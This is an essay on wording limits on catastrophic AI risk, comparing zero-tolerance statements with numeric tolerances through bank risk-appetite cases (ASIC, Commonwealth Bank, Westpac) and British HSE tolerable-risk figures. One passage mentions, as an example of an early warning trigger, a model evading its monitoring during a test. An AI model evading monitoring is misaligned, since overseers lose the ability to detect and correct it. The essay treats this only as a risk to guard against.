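# Zero tolerance or a stated number: how to word the limit on catastrophic risk from AI

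## Two ways to write down a limit on catastrophe

Organizations whose work could cause a disaster often write down in advance how much of that risk they will accept, usually in one of two forms. A zero-tolerance statement rules out an outcome or a kind of conduct without giving a probability. Banks commonly write their limits on staff misconduct this way. A numeric tolerance sets a maximum probability or frequency for harm of a specified severity. In American aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable.

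*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts those two figures with the practice of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. These companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger required safeguards and stand in for a direct measure of risk. The practical question is which wording staff can follow and outsiders can enforce, and it is hardest to answer for the worst outcome, human extinction.

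### Appetite, capacity, limit and indicator

Much of the vocabulary comes from banking. In 2011 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that works on financial regulation for the G20 countries, found that few institutions had risk appetite frameworks that they and their supervisors could act on and measure. Its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) set out common definitions.

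The Board defines risk appetite as the total amount and the types of risk an institution is willing to take to reach its objectives. A risk appetite statement records this in writing. Risk capacity is the most risk the institution could take, given its resources, before it broke its capital and liquidity requirements or failed in its obligations to depositors and other customers. Risk appetite must not exceed risk capacity. Risk limits divide the appetite among business lines and types of risk, and the risk profile is the institution's actual exposure at a given moment.

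Suppose a bank could lose $10 billion before it breached its capital requirements. That is its risk capacity. Its board is willing to put $4 billion at risk, which is its risk appetite. The board might then set the trading desk a limit of $500 million. If the desk's positions could lose $420 million this afternoon, that exposure is part of the bank's risk profile.

The Board mentions indicators without defining them. In ordinary use, a key risk indicator is a quantity that staff track to see whether a risk is rising, usually with a warning level and a breach level. Boultwood (2025), writing for the Global Association of Risk Professionals, says that when an indicator crosses a threshold, the person responsible for the risk must alert senior leadership, who decide what to do. She adds that organizations often set their first indicators from historical data, which is a serious problem for a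 catastrophe that has never happened.

The Financial Stability Board's scheme has a place for prohibitions. Its consultation draft of July 2013 defined the appetite statement by the risk a firm is willing to accept, and the final text in November changed this to "to accept, or to avoid". The draft also tied qualitative statements to risks that are hard to measure, a condition the final text dropped. But the Board still asked for some boundary or indicator alongside the words, and it wanted limits to be measurable even for risks such as damage to reputation, if only through a qualitative assessment. By that standard, a limit that says only "we will not tolerate this" is incomplete.

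The scheme is also poorly suited to extinction because it measures loss in earnings, capital and liquidity, which are mainly the institution's own losses. No company could absorb the death of everyone, and nearly all of those who would die have no say in its risk appetite.

### One outcome, two sentences

Here are the two forms applied to the same outcome. Both sentences are illustrations.

> We have zero tolerance for human extinction caused by our AI models.

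> The probability that our AI models cause human extinction will not exceed one in a million in any year.

Everyone can agree to the first sentence, but it gives little help to a manager deciding whether to release a model. Under the second, she needs an estimate or has to admit that nobody can produce one. People can also debate the second sentence's specific terms. "In any year" matters because if the same figure applied to each model instead, a company that released twelve models a year would be accepting about twelve times the risk. "Our AI models" matters because ten companies that each ran a one-in-a-million risk would together expose the world to a risk of about one in 100,000.

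*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses AI developers' policies for limiting severe risks, shows how vague a prohibition can be. One developer scored 10% for defining its risk tolerance even qualitatively. It had ruled out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the phrase. The assessors asked for a maximum for each type of risk, ideally stated as a probability and a severity, and separate from the key risk indicators. They also argued that a company that declines to state a tolerance will still operate with one. That seems right, because releasing a model means accepting whatever risk it carries.

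However, numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, as Ziosi and colleagues note. A company could publish "one in a million" with no method behind it, and the figure would constrain its staff no more than the prohibition does.

### Three readings of "zero tolerance"

People who write "zero tolerance" may mean any of three very different commitments: that the outcome must have zero probability, that no incident may occur, or that no incident may go without a response.

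Read literally, zero tolerance means zero probability, which forbids any activity that carries some risk of catastrophe, however small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk describes the same problem with moral rights. If a person's right not to be killed also meant that others may not do anything that raises her chance of dying, even slightly, nobody would be allowed to drive a car in the town where she lives. The entry calls such a strict rule "untenable in social practice".

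Adding safeguards can reduce a risk but cannot bring it to literally zero. If three safety valves each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion times. A single fire in the hall that houses them could also destroy all three. Only removing the hazard itself, for instance by replacing a flammable material with one that cannot burn, eliminates the risk from it. The UN System Chief Executives Board's *Guidelines on Risk Appetite Statements* (2019) describe the pursuit of zero risk as "prohibitively costly". An AI developer that meant its zero literally would have to stop building any model that might conceivably cause the outcome. That policy is coherent, but a developer that continues to build such models is not following it.

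A numeric limit has its own philosophical problem. Robert Nozick, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, pointed out that a moral tradition in which stealing a pin violates someone's rights sets no minimum size for a harm. Within that tradition, a minimum probability looks as arbitrary as a minimum size. The encyclopedia's tentative answer is that people may expose one another to risk when the exposure is part of a fair system that benefits those exposed. If so, a low number is not enough to justify a numeric tolerance.

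More often, managers mean that no incident may occur. Boultwood gives the example of a large financial institution with zero tolerance for the death of a worker. Anyone can check that limit by counting deaths, but only afterwards, and the count is a poor guide to the danger. A plant with a one-in-100 yearly chance of a fatal explosion will get through a year without one 99 times out of 100. In a similar example from the encyclopedia, engineers send a very heavy load over a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing, and the bridge holds. If we judged their decision by the result, we would have to call it right, which almost nobody would accept.

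Counting incidents can also discourage people from reporting them, a problem some aid agencies address in their policies. *Preventing Sexual Exploitation, Abuse and Harassment Policy* (2019), which Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) wrote for its staff and partners, states, "Zero tolerance is not the same as zero incidents." DFAT expected that reports might rise as safeguards improved, because victims would feel safer coming forward. The Darwin Initiative's *Safeguarding Policy (Template)*, a model policy for funded projects, also warns against penalizing reports.

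DFAT instead defined zero tolerance as "acting on every allegation in a fair and reasonable way". On this reading, no incident may go unanswered, which has the advantage that an auditor can check what happened to each allegation. DFAT gave staff and partners two working days to report an alleged incident. DFAT's *Protection from Sexual Exploitation, Abuse and Harassment Policy* (2025) cut that to 24 hours. But a duty to respond doesn't limit the risk itself. An agency with five allegations and an agency with 500 both comply if they deal properly with each one. The 2025 policy partly addresses this by extending zero tolerance to the acts themselves and to inaction in preventing them, but it sets no level of risk.

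An organization can combine a ban on incidents with a duty to respond to them. A sample statement in the FAIR Institute's *Creating Cyber Risk Tolerance Statements* allows zero unauthorized access events on production systems and requires an immediate incident response and a notice to executives if one occurs. This works for an intrusion because the company still exists afterward and can respond. Nobody could respond after an extinction, so the duty has to be triggered by an earlier event, such as a model evading its monitoring during a test. Such a rule is an operating limit, which covers something staff can observe and control and requires a set response when breached.

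This suggests why prohibitions suit misconduct better than accidents. The encyclopedia contrasts throwing a brick down at a person, which is an attack, with throwing one down without checking whether anyone is below, which imposes a risk. An employee can obey an absolute rule against taking bribes by never taking one, but she has no comparable way to obey a rule against a probability of harm.

### Individual risk, societal risk and the chance over 50 years

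A numeric tolerance for deaths can limit individual risk or societal risk. Individual risk is the yearly probability that the hazard kills or seriously harms a person at a given place or in a given job. Societal risk is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people.

Suppose a storage tank has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill everyone within 500 metres. If the only people within that distance are two farmhouse residents who never leave home, each has an individual risk of one in 100,000 a year. If the farmhouse were replaced by an estate of 2,000 people who also never leave home, each would have the same individual risk, but the societal risk would be higher. The yearly frequency of an accident that kills at least 100 people would rise from zero to one in 100,000.

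People disagree about whether large accidents deserve extra weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a one-in-1,000 chance that one person dies with a one-in-100,000 chance that fifty die. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second, so someone who counts only expected deaths must choose the second. Many people would still choose the first to avoid the chance of fifty deaths, and the encyclopedia treats that caution as morally reasonable. A separate limit on societal risk is one way to write that caution into a rule.

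Yearly figures also make the risk over many years sound smaller than it is. If the yearly probability p stays the same and each year is independent, the chance of at least one event in 50 years is 1 − (1 − p)^50.

| Yearly probability | Chance over 50 years |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 39.5% |
| 1 in 200 | 22.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5%, or about 1 in 200 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005%, or about 1 in 20,000 |

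When the yearly probability of catastrophe is small, multiplying it by 50 gives roughly the probability over 50 years. A society that wanted no more than a 1% chance over 50 years would therefore need a yearly limit of about one in 5,000.

### Extinction-level harm

Extinction-level harm means the death of every human being, or of so many that the species cannot recover. When an event kills everyone, each person's individual risk from it is the same as the event's yearly probability. Even so, a limit borrowed from ordinary safety rules would allow an alarming risk of extinction. One in 10,000 a year may be a defensible ceiling for one worker's risk of death, but it would permit a chance of about one in 200 that humanity ends within 50 years.

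There is also no record of past losses from which to estimate the probability. A bank can study thousands of frauds, but human extinction has never happened. No one would be alive to observe it if it had, so our survival is arguably weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Even setting that aside, a statistician who observes n independent years without an event can say with 95% confidence only that the yearly probability is below roughly 3/n. Supporting a figure of one in a million would therefore take about three million uneventful years under similar conditions. Frontier AI has existed for only a handful of years, and the systems keep changing.

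That leaves models and judgement. Nuclear engineers use fault trees, which trace an accident back to its possible causes, and event trees, which follow an initial failure forward to its possible outcomes. Where there is no data, analysts can ask experts for probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues describe such modelling as still young for frontier AI. They single out loss of control over AI systems as a risk without relevant historical data, and they consider the proper use of expert estimates underexplored. Any number for extinction is therefore likely to rest heavily on judgement, so the choice of who makes that judgement matters a good deal.

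### Five questions to ask of any limit

The wording of a limit is only part of what makes it work. Five questions apply equally to a prohibition and a number.

1. What is the measured quantity? It may be the harm itself, such as deaths per year, or a stand-in, such as a model's score on a test. A stand-in is easier to observe, but the link to the harm then needs its own evidence.

2. Who measures it, and by what method? The Financial Stability Board wants internal audit or another independent assessor to examine a bank's measurement techniques, so that the people taking the risk are not the only ones estimating it.

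3. Does a breach show before the harm? A trading desk can exceed its limit on Monday without having lost any money. With a limit of zero deaths, the first sign of a breach is a death.

4. What must then stop? In its July 2013 draft the Financial Stability Board told directors to decide what action to take over a breach, "if any". The final version has them ensure that appropriate action follows, which is firmer, though it still leaves the action for the bank to choose. A limit that names the activity to halt leaves less room for argument on the day.

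5. Who outside the organization can compel it? The Board expects chief executives to have a policy for notifying the supervisor of serious breaches, and a supervisor has legal powers over the bank. A funder can have leverage too: DFAT may suspend or terminate its agreement with a partner that breaks the safeguarding policy.

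## Banks: zero tolerance for misconduct and broken rules

A bank expects some borrowers to default, so its board can set limits on lending as amounts of money. Hardly any board would write down an acceptable amount of bribery or money laundering, so boards usually word those limits as prohibitions. Australian regulators have closely examined how such prohibitions affect what happens inside a firm.

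The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, read the risk appetite statements of seven large financial firms for its *Director and officer oversight of non-financial risk report* (2019). Some firms wrote that "we comply with all laws" or that "full regulatory compliance is required". Others had no appetite for breaches that were intentional, deliberate or negligent. One firm ruled out "deliberate, material or notable systemic breaches". A milder version was an "extremely limited and reducing tolerance". One firm gave no compliance appetite for the listed parent company, calling it "not applicable", and relied on its subsidiaries' statements.

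"We comply with all laws" forbids every breach, including a report sent a day late because a server failed. A ban on deliberate breaches would allow a thousand late reports if nobody meant to send them late.

The Financial Stability Board lists conduct, reputation, money laundering and unethical practices among the risks that are "more difficult to quantify". People who launder money hide it, for example, so a bank can count only the cases it catches, and a rising count may mean more crime or better detection. Any financial loss may come years later as a single large penalty, and directors may see no sign of the problem in the bank's losses until then.

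The Financial Stability Board allows qualitative statements for such risks, but wants them to complement quantitative measures. The statements should set the tone and explain why the bank takes or avoids a kind of risk, and pay schemes should give staff a reason to stay within the bank's risk appetite. The Board also expects directors to review qualitative measures of conduct risk regularly, and it says limits should not be "overly complicated, ambiguous, or subjective". A bank that prohibits misconduct in writing therefore still has to find something to monitor.

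### From one sentence to a red level

Suppose a bank starts from "we comply with all laws". A compliance manager cannot monitor that directly, so she picks a particular duty, such as detecting and reporting suspicious payments, and works out what it requires. Software has to flag unusual payments, staff have to review the alerts in time and keep their training up to date, and someone has to fix any faults that auditors find. Each step produces something she can count.

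Finally, she sets two levels for each count. One firm in ASIC's review had an amber "early warning" level and a red "intervention" level. Amber meant that the board and management should discuss the risk. Red meant that the firm was outside its risk appetite and had to act to get back within it. ASIC thought this worked well, but only two of the seven firms had any measure that showed when they were approaching their limit on compliance risk.

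Here is what the manager's list might look like. The figures are invented.

| Indicator | Amber from | Red from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts that staff have not reviewed by the deadline | 1% | 3% |
| Staff who are late with compulsory training | 2% | 5% |
| Audit findings that repeat an earlier finding | 1 | 3 |
| Average time to fix a breach of the law | 30 days | 60 days |

Every red level is above zero. If the software raises 200,000 alerts a year, staff can miss the deadline on 5,900 of them and the bank will still report that it is within its risk appetite. The last row limits the time taken to fix breaches, which makes sense only if there will be breaches to fix, yet the bank has said that it complies with all laws.

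A defender of the sentence could reply that a late alert is not a crime. If the sentence had been "we have zero tolerance for money laundering", the indicators would describe the state of the bank's defences without contradicting it. That reply is fair, but it leaves the prohibition itself unmeasured, and the limit staff actually work to is 3% of alerts.

The reply doesn't help when the indicator counts the breaches themselves. One firm in ASIC's review had just three measures of compliance risk: the number of new, significant and reportable breaches of law, the number of breaches of certain policies, and an internal compliance measure. Two of the three had both a trigger and a limit, so at least one of the breach counts did. A count that triggers a warning before it reaches its limit has to allow at least one breach. ASIC kept the firms anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell whether this one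 had also promised full compliance.

A bank can make its indicator turn red at the first breach when the breach is a deliberate act, such as taking a bribe. This is much less useful for an automated process. Suppose a bank has to send four million reports a year and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of going wrong. The bank should expect about four failures a year, and has only about a 2% chance of getting through a year without any. The indicator would almost always be red, in good years and bad, so the board would learn very little from it.

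### Seven firms and their own limits

ASIC's review shows what happened when firms did go red. Its Corporate Governance Taskforce chose AMP, ANZ, Commonwealth Bank, Insurance Australia Group, IOOF, National Australia Bank and Westpac. It deliberately picked large firms because it thought they should have the most mature procedures. The sample therefore provides little evidence about smaller companies, but poor results are harder to excuse in large ones.

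The Taskforce used compulsory powers to obtain more than 29,000 documents, including agendas, papers and minutes from selected meetings of boards and their risk committees. It also held 60 voluntary interviews with directors and executives. It focused on compliance risk, the risk of penalties, losses or a damaged reputation when a firm fails to follow laws, rules or codes. Compliance risk is one of the non-financial risks, along with operational risk (failed processes, people and systems) and conduct risk (unethical or unlawful behaviour by staff).

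ASIC found that managers ran their firms outside the board's appetite for non-financial risk "for months or years at a time", and at several firms this was normal. It published figures for two firms. At one, all three financial risks stayed within appetite throughout 2017 and 2018, while two of the three non-financial risks were outside appetite and the third was close to the limit. At the other, 62% of the measures of non-financial risk were outside appetite or approaching the limit in September 2018, compared with 6% of the measures of financial risk. One non-financial risk there had been outside appetite for 30 months in a row.

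Time spent outside appetite is a poor measure of how badly a firm behaved, because a strict limit is easier to exceed than a loose one, and a firm that promises to obey every law is outside its appetite the first time it breaks one. It is much better evidence of how the firm responded to exceeding its limit. At the firm with two risks outside appetite for two years, the risk committee discussed particular problems as they came up, but ASIC found no clear evidence in the minutes that the committee urgently sought to bring the firm back within its limits. ASIC concluded that the firm had tacitly accepted being outside them.

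One problem was that firms often did not measure what they had ruled out. Firms that ruled out deliberate or negligent breaches mostly recorded the type of breach, not how it came about. The firm that ruled out "deliberate, material or notable systemic breaches" measured only material breaches, so its board could not have known whether the firm was meeting its commitment.

At two firms, ASIC met board members who could not explain the measures for compliance risk or who understood some of them inconsistently. At another, the chief risk officer doubted the accuracy of one measure and expected the firm to drop it, while the chair of the board's risk committee defended it and knew of no such plan. Most measures counted breaches that had already happened. A few firms had started to track earlier signs, such as audit problems that came back after they were closed.

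Even a good measure was useful only if the directors saw it. The papers for a risk committee meeting averaged 293 pages across the firms and 703 at one of them. One chief risk officer's report mostly detailed the risks rated green before those over their limits.

### Three red audits at Commonwealth Bank

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, had already ordered an inquiry into one of the seven firms, Commonwealth Bank. It announced the inquiry in August 2017 after a series of scandals at the bank, including the sale of unsuitable credit card insurance and a money-laundering case brought by AUSTRAC, the national financial intelligence agency. Laker, Broadbent and Samuel (2018) conducted the inquiry and, after a little over six months' work, reported their findings in *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia*. They and their team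 interviewed directors and staff, surveyed employees, and read board papers and minutes, concentrating on the previous five years.

Commonwealth Bank's risk reports compared each risk with the bank's risk appetite statement, so the board could leave a risk to executives until it crossed a set level. This saves directors a lot of time, but it works only if the indicator changes when the risk does. Until October 2017, the board's risk committee received only aggregate figures on untested or unsatisfactory controls for operational and compliance risk.

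An aggregate indicator can hide the failure of every control against one risk. Suppose a bank has 200 controls, ten of which guard against money laundering, and the indicator turns red when 10% of all controls are unsatisfactory. If all ten money-laundering controls fail and the others work, the indicator stands at 5%, so it does not alert the board even though the bank has no working defence against money laundering. Commonwealth Bank later split its figures into seven themes, but Laker and colleagues warned that a theme could still hide a spike in one important indicator.

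The bank's internal auditors did have a stronger warning, a "Red" rating for reports on the most serious weaknesses. They gave that rating to a report on the bank's anti-money-laundering controls in 2013. In a second Red report, in 2015, they wrote that an issue from 2013 had not progressed because nobody was responsible for the processes concerned. In the third, in September 2016, they found that significant issues from both earlier audits were still open, including some that had to be reopened because staff had fixed them inadequately.

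The board's audit committee did little to speed up repairs. Its members did not routinely receive the Red reports or ask for them, and relied on summaries. The committee did not routinely require the managers responsible for the problems to appear before it. Staff could extend the deadline for a repair without the committee's approval, and a significant number of audit issues had their deadlines extended at least twice. When the committee discussed the second money-laundering report in August 2015, it did not formally ask the risk committee to reconsider the bank's exposure. Money-laundering compliance did not appear as the bank's top operational risk in the risk committee's reports until November 2016.

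Better wording in the appetite statement might not have changed this. The auditors had already measured the problem and reported their worst rating three times. But a Red report didn't automatically trigger any consequence, such as a halt to some activity or a cut in someone's pay. The inquiry found that the pay system had "little sting" for senior managers before AUSTRAC went to court.

The inquiry also found that the bank had too readily accepted good intentions as an excuse for poor results. An appetite statement that forbids only deliberate breaches risks the same mistake, because in a firm where most people mean well, neglected systems can harm customers and the public without anyone breaching the limit.

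### Westpac's 23 million contraventions

Westpac's case shows how large an unintended failure can become. Banks in Australia must report international transfers to AUSTRAC, which uses the reports to trace money laundering and terrorism financing. Justice Beach (2020) ordered Westpac to pay A$1.3 billion for failures in that reporting and in related controls (*Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre v Westpac Banking Corporation*). Westpac had admitted the contraventions and agreed on the sum with AUSTRAC.

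| Failure | Contraventions |
| --- | --- |
| Missing the deadline for reports of international transfers | 19,502,841 |
| Failing to keep transfer records for seven years | 3,516,238 |
| Failing to give reports that contained payers' names | 76,144 |
| Failing to pass required details to another institution | 10,540 |
| Inadequate monitoring of customers | 262 |
| Inadequate assessments of correspondent banks | 96 |

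The total of about 23.1 million leaves out one category that the court could not count. Westpac's anti-money-laundering programme fell short of the rules for six years, and the bank broke the law each time it began to provide a regulated service to a customer in that time. Westpac failed to report transfers worth more than A$11 billion, according to the Australian Minister for Home Affairs' *Record penalty for breaches of anti-money laundering laws* (2020).

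Some of the gravest failures in the table are among its smallest numbers. Westpac did not properly monitor 262 customers whose account activity matched known signs of payment for child exploitation material. Mondaq's *Biggest ever anti-money laundering payout but no executives criminally prosecuted*, a legal commentary, says that Westpac was publicly claiming "zero tolerance" for slavery and human trafficking a year before the scandal broke. If so, the bank may well have meant it, but such a declaration does nothing to detect the payments. Detecting them takes software, trained staff and someone responsible for both.

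Westpac lacked some of these. AdviserVoice's *Westpac releases findings into AUSTRAC Statement of Claim issues* (2020) reproduces the bank's own account of what went wrong. Westpac traced the missing transfer reports to a mixture of technology and human error that went back to 2009. It blamed the failures over child exploitation on deficient processes, made worse by poor individual judgement. It also gave three broader causes: parts of the bank did not understand the risk well enough, nobody had clear responsibility for compliance from end to end, and the bank had too little expertise and too few resources.

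Beach accepted that the contraventions were not deliberate. Some of the seven firms ruled out only deliberate breaches, and a bank with that wording in its appetite statement could have committed all 23 million and remained within its appetite. Adding "negligent", as other firms did, would close much of that gap, provided the bank investigated the cause of each breach.

The bank also missed chances to find the problem. In 2013, after questions from AUSTRAC, its staff wrote a report that identified several weaknesses in its transfer reporting, but they did not notice that reports were missing. AUSTRAC then recommended a review of the payment instructions that Westpac had not reported. The review, which AUSTRAC received in June 2014, also missed the problem. When staff eventually found the gap, they did not escalate it properly.

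So for a period, millions of reports were overdue and the bank did not know it. An indicator that counted known reporting failures would have looked healthy throughout. A numeric limit on late reports would have failed in the same way as a prohibition, because both would have relied on the same faulty count. An independent check might have caught the problem by comparing the number of transfers that left the payment system with the number of reports that reached AUSTRAC.

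### The case for absolute wording

Despite this record, banks should keep absolute wording for some kinds of misconduct rather than publish the numbers they really work to.

If a bank's board replaced its ban on bribery with a limit of five bribes a year, an employee caught taking the third could argue that the bank had allowed for it. Her colleagues might conclude that the bank objected only to frequent bribery. A ban avoids both problems. It also makes dismissal simpler, since the manager has to show only that the employee took a bribe. New employees learn from it what conduct the bank expects, which matters in a business where much of the work is unsupervised.

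The law also supports zero tolerance. Parliament did not permit banks a set number of late reports, and Beach reasoned that a substantial penalty was needed to show banks that even minor breaches have serious consequences. He also repeated an earlier ruling that a penalty must not become "an acceptable cost of doing business". A board that wrote "we will accept up to 40 breaches of the money-laundering law each year" would seem to have accepted penalties as such a cost, and its statement would be written evidence of that.

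ASIC accepted part of this defence. It agreed that an aspirational statement "sends a message to staff", but said that a lack of accountability and consequences seriously weakens the message. It added that a firm may confuse or even mislead employees and regulators if it claims to require full compliance when it knows it has never achieved it. Staff learn a norm partly by seeing what happens when someone breaks it, and at Commonwealth Bank they could see that three Red audits had little effect on their seniors' pay.

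The argument about dismissal covers fewer cases than it first seems to. It works for an employee who takes a bribe, because she could have refused. At Westpac, most of the contraventions came from systems that failed to send 19.5 million reports, and no single employee had decided not to send them. This happened even though the bank had spent A$632 million on financial crime compliance since 2014. Telling staff to obey every law could not have helped them find reports they did not know were missing.

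The worry that people will treat a limit as a quota is stronger for bribes than for error rates, but it applies to both. If red starts at 3% of alerts, a short-staffed manager may let the figure rise to 2.9%. An amber level at 1% is meant to prevent this, but it works only if reaching amber leads to a conversation the manager would rather avoid.

The Australian reviews cannot show whether absolute wording makes conduct worse. ASIC did not compare the compliance records of firms that used it with those of firms that did not, and seven firms would be too few for a reliable answer. The evidence does support treating acts that a person can simply refrain from differently from processes that will sometimes fail. A bank can ban the acts and set the red level at a single case. The processes need a stated error rate and an independent check that the count is complete. A bank can use both approaches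 without contradicting itself, as long as its appetite statement doesn't claim that the processes never fail.

### What supervisors asked banks to change

Neither Australian regulator told banks to give up absolute wording. They concentrated on the connection between the sentence, the measurement and the response.

Laker and colleagues recommended that Commonwealth Bank's audit committee deal directly with the managers responsible for significant problems and hold them to account for fixing the problems on time. They also recommended that the board receive early signs of emerging non-financial risks and that the bank set up a senior executive committee for those risks. By the time the inquiry reported, the audit committee had begun to receive full copies of Red reports.

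The bank also gave APRA an enforceable undertaking, which was much more specific than an appetite statement. According to Commonwealth Bank's announcement to investors (2018), the bank had 60 days to establish a plan that APRA agreed to, with measurable responses to each recommendation, a timeline and a named executive responsible for each action. An independent reviewer, approved by APRA, would check the bank's progress and report to APRA every three months.

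ASIC wanted boards in general to ask whether their stated appetite for compliance risk was their real one and, if not, what the statement was for. Measures should cover what the statement forbids, so a firm that rules out deliberate breaches should try to record which breaches were deliberate. They should also include warning signs that come before a breach. ASIC praised statements that also set out how staff should identify, escalate and repair a breach. This detail brings the statements closer to the promise that no incident will go unanswered.

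ASIC's most demanding suggestion was that, if managers had no tangible and timely plan to get back within appetite, the board should consider whether they needed to stop the practices that had put the firm outside it. One of the seven firms said that it would change how it provided certain products and services if it expected to be outside its appetite for a long time. ASIC also listed reviewing the stated appetite among the short-term options. An honest revision would at least show staff and regulators how much risk the firm was running, even though the option sounds like permission to loosen a limit the firm has exceeded.

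ASIC wanted the stated appetite to match the real one, and it also wanted compliance with the law to be a high priority. These demands conflict because a large bank in practice tolerates some late reports, while the law allows none. The phrase "extremely limited and reducing tolerance", which ASIC found in its review, is an attempt to satisfy both. It is more candid than a promise of full compliance, but it doesn't define "extremely limited".

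An independent panel reviewed the Westpac board's handling of financial crime. *How should directors manage non-financial risk*, an article from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), reports the panel's view that traffic-light scores against the risk appetite are useful, but that deeper issues also need routine attention and perhaps other kinds of report. The panel was particularly concerned about processes that lack a strong advocate in the company, which managers do not track daily as they do financial results.

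### Who did the enforcing

AUSTRAC took Westpac to court under the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006, not for breaking the bank's own risk appetite statement. The Act would have applied in the same way if Westpac had never written one. AUSTRAC's *Westpac ordered to pay $1.3 billion penalty* likewise refers to firms' legal obligations.

The Act also set the maximum penalty for a company, which was between A$17 million and A$21 million for each contravention in the period, depending on the date. Fewer than 80 contraventions at the lower maximum would have reached A$1.3 billion. Beach called the theoretical maximum for all the contraventions "immense" and did not calculate it. He considered groups of related contraventions and asked whether the agreed sum was large enough to deter Westpac and other banks without being out of proportion to what Westpac had done.

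The Act requires the court to consider all relevant matters, including the nature and extent of the contravention, the loss or damage, the circumstances and any earlier findings of similar conduct. A bank's stated risk appetite is not on that list, but it could still matter indirectly, because courts also look at whether a company had compliance systems and whether its directors knew the facts. A board that had received red readings for two years and done nothing would have trouble claiming ignorance. An appetite statement with real indicators can therefore help a regulator prove a case, which may be one reason boards prefer vaguer ones.

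Under Australian law, APRA's prudential standards require the firms it regulates to have a risk appetite statement approved by the board. A regulator can therefore insist that a bank write down its limit and can criticize the bank for ignoring it. ASIC described the examples in its report as illustrations that imposed no particular rules.

How well penalties deter misconduct is less clear. Commonwealth Bank paid the previous record penalty, A$700 million, in 2018 for breaching the same Act. Westpac's contraventions continued until November 2019, although it had begun a large programme of improvements by then. Penalties also come after the harm, which is workable for late reports because the bank survives to pay and its competitors can learn from its example.

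Westpac's shareholders bore the A$1.3 billion penalty, not the people who had been running the bank. According to Mondaq, the chief executive resigned with a payout worth millions, the chairman retired, and senior managers and directors faced no legal sanctions.

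## Britain: tolerable risk around hazardous sites

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, has published the risk of death it will tolerate from industry, unlike the bank boards that simply prohibit misconduct. The main figures are in HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

| Harm | Yearly frequency | What the figure marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
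| Death of an individual worker | 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable above this |
| Death of an individual member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable above this |
| Death of an individual worker or member of the public | 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable below this |
| One accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable above this |

If a risk is unacceptable, HSE would in principle rule out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. Below one in a million, HSE doesn't usually ask for more precautions unless reasonably practicable ones are available. A risk in the wide range between these levels is tolerable only if the operator keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

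HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit but keep it under review and reduce it where they can. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. This distinction lets a regulator publish a number without saying that it is content with the deaths expected at that level of risk.

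HSE would tolerate an accident that kills 50 people more often than it would tolerate the death of a particular member of the public. These limits can be consistent because an accident usually kills only some of the people nearby. Suppose 5,000 people live around a site and an accident there would kill 50 of them, with the wind determining which 50. If the accident has a one-in-5,000 chance of happening each year, the average resident's annual risk of death from it is one in 500,000.

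The 50-death limit also applies separately to each major industrial activity, such as a chemical site or a pipeline. If 100 sites were all at the limit, Britain could expect a 50-death accident about once every 50 years.

### Where the figures came from

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He wanted the evaluation of risk to be based on public opinion. HSE published a first version in 1988 and revised it in 1992, after public comment and a second inquiry. HSE agreed that experts alone should not decide what is tolerable, because other people have to bear the risk.

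HSE nevertheless took its figures largely from risks that people were already running. The highest risk of death that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted was about one in 1,000 a year, though fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and demolition workers, faced more. HSE made that the limit for workers and set a limit ten times stricter for the public, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It chose one in a million as broadly acceptable because that was roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, which doesn't lead people to change how they live.

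This method shows what people put up with, which may differ from what they would choose. A miner might have accepted a one-in-1,000 risk because the pit was the only large employer in his town. The factor of ten between the limits for workers and the public is also a judgement.

The second inquiry was into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point. Michael Barnes, who led it, wanted a limit of one in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept the limit at one in 10,000 for large industrial plants in general but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, which it thought could broadly meet it.

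Barnes also suggested that the average risk to workers at a plant should not exceed one in 5,000. HSE declined to make this a regulatory standard because an operator could lower the average by including office staff, without making anyone safer. HSE assesses the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure, so that an operator can't replace its workers every few months and claim that each of them faced very little risk.

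The 50-death criterion came from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people lived close to several industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE based its limit on that decision. It warned that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a dam burst or a stadium crush, so applying it to extinction would take it very far from its original use.

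### The duty to go below the limit

The legal test behind ALARP comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a coal mine. According to a summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every underground travelling road. An owner who failed could escape civil liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to avoid the breach.

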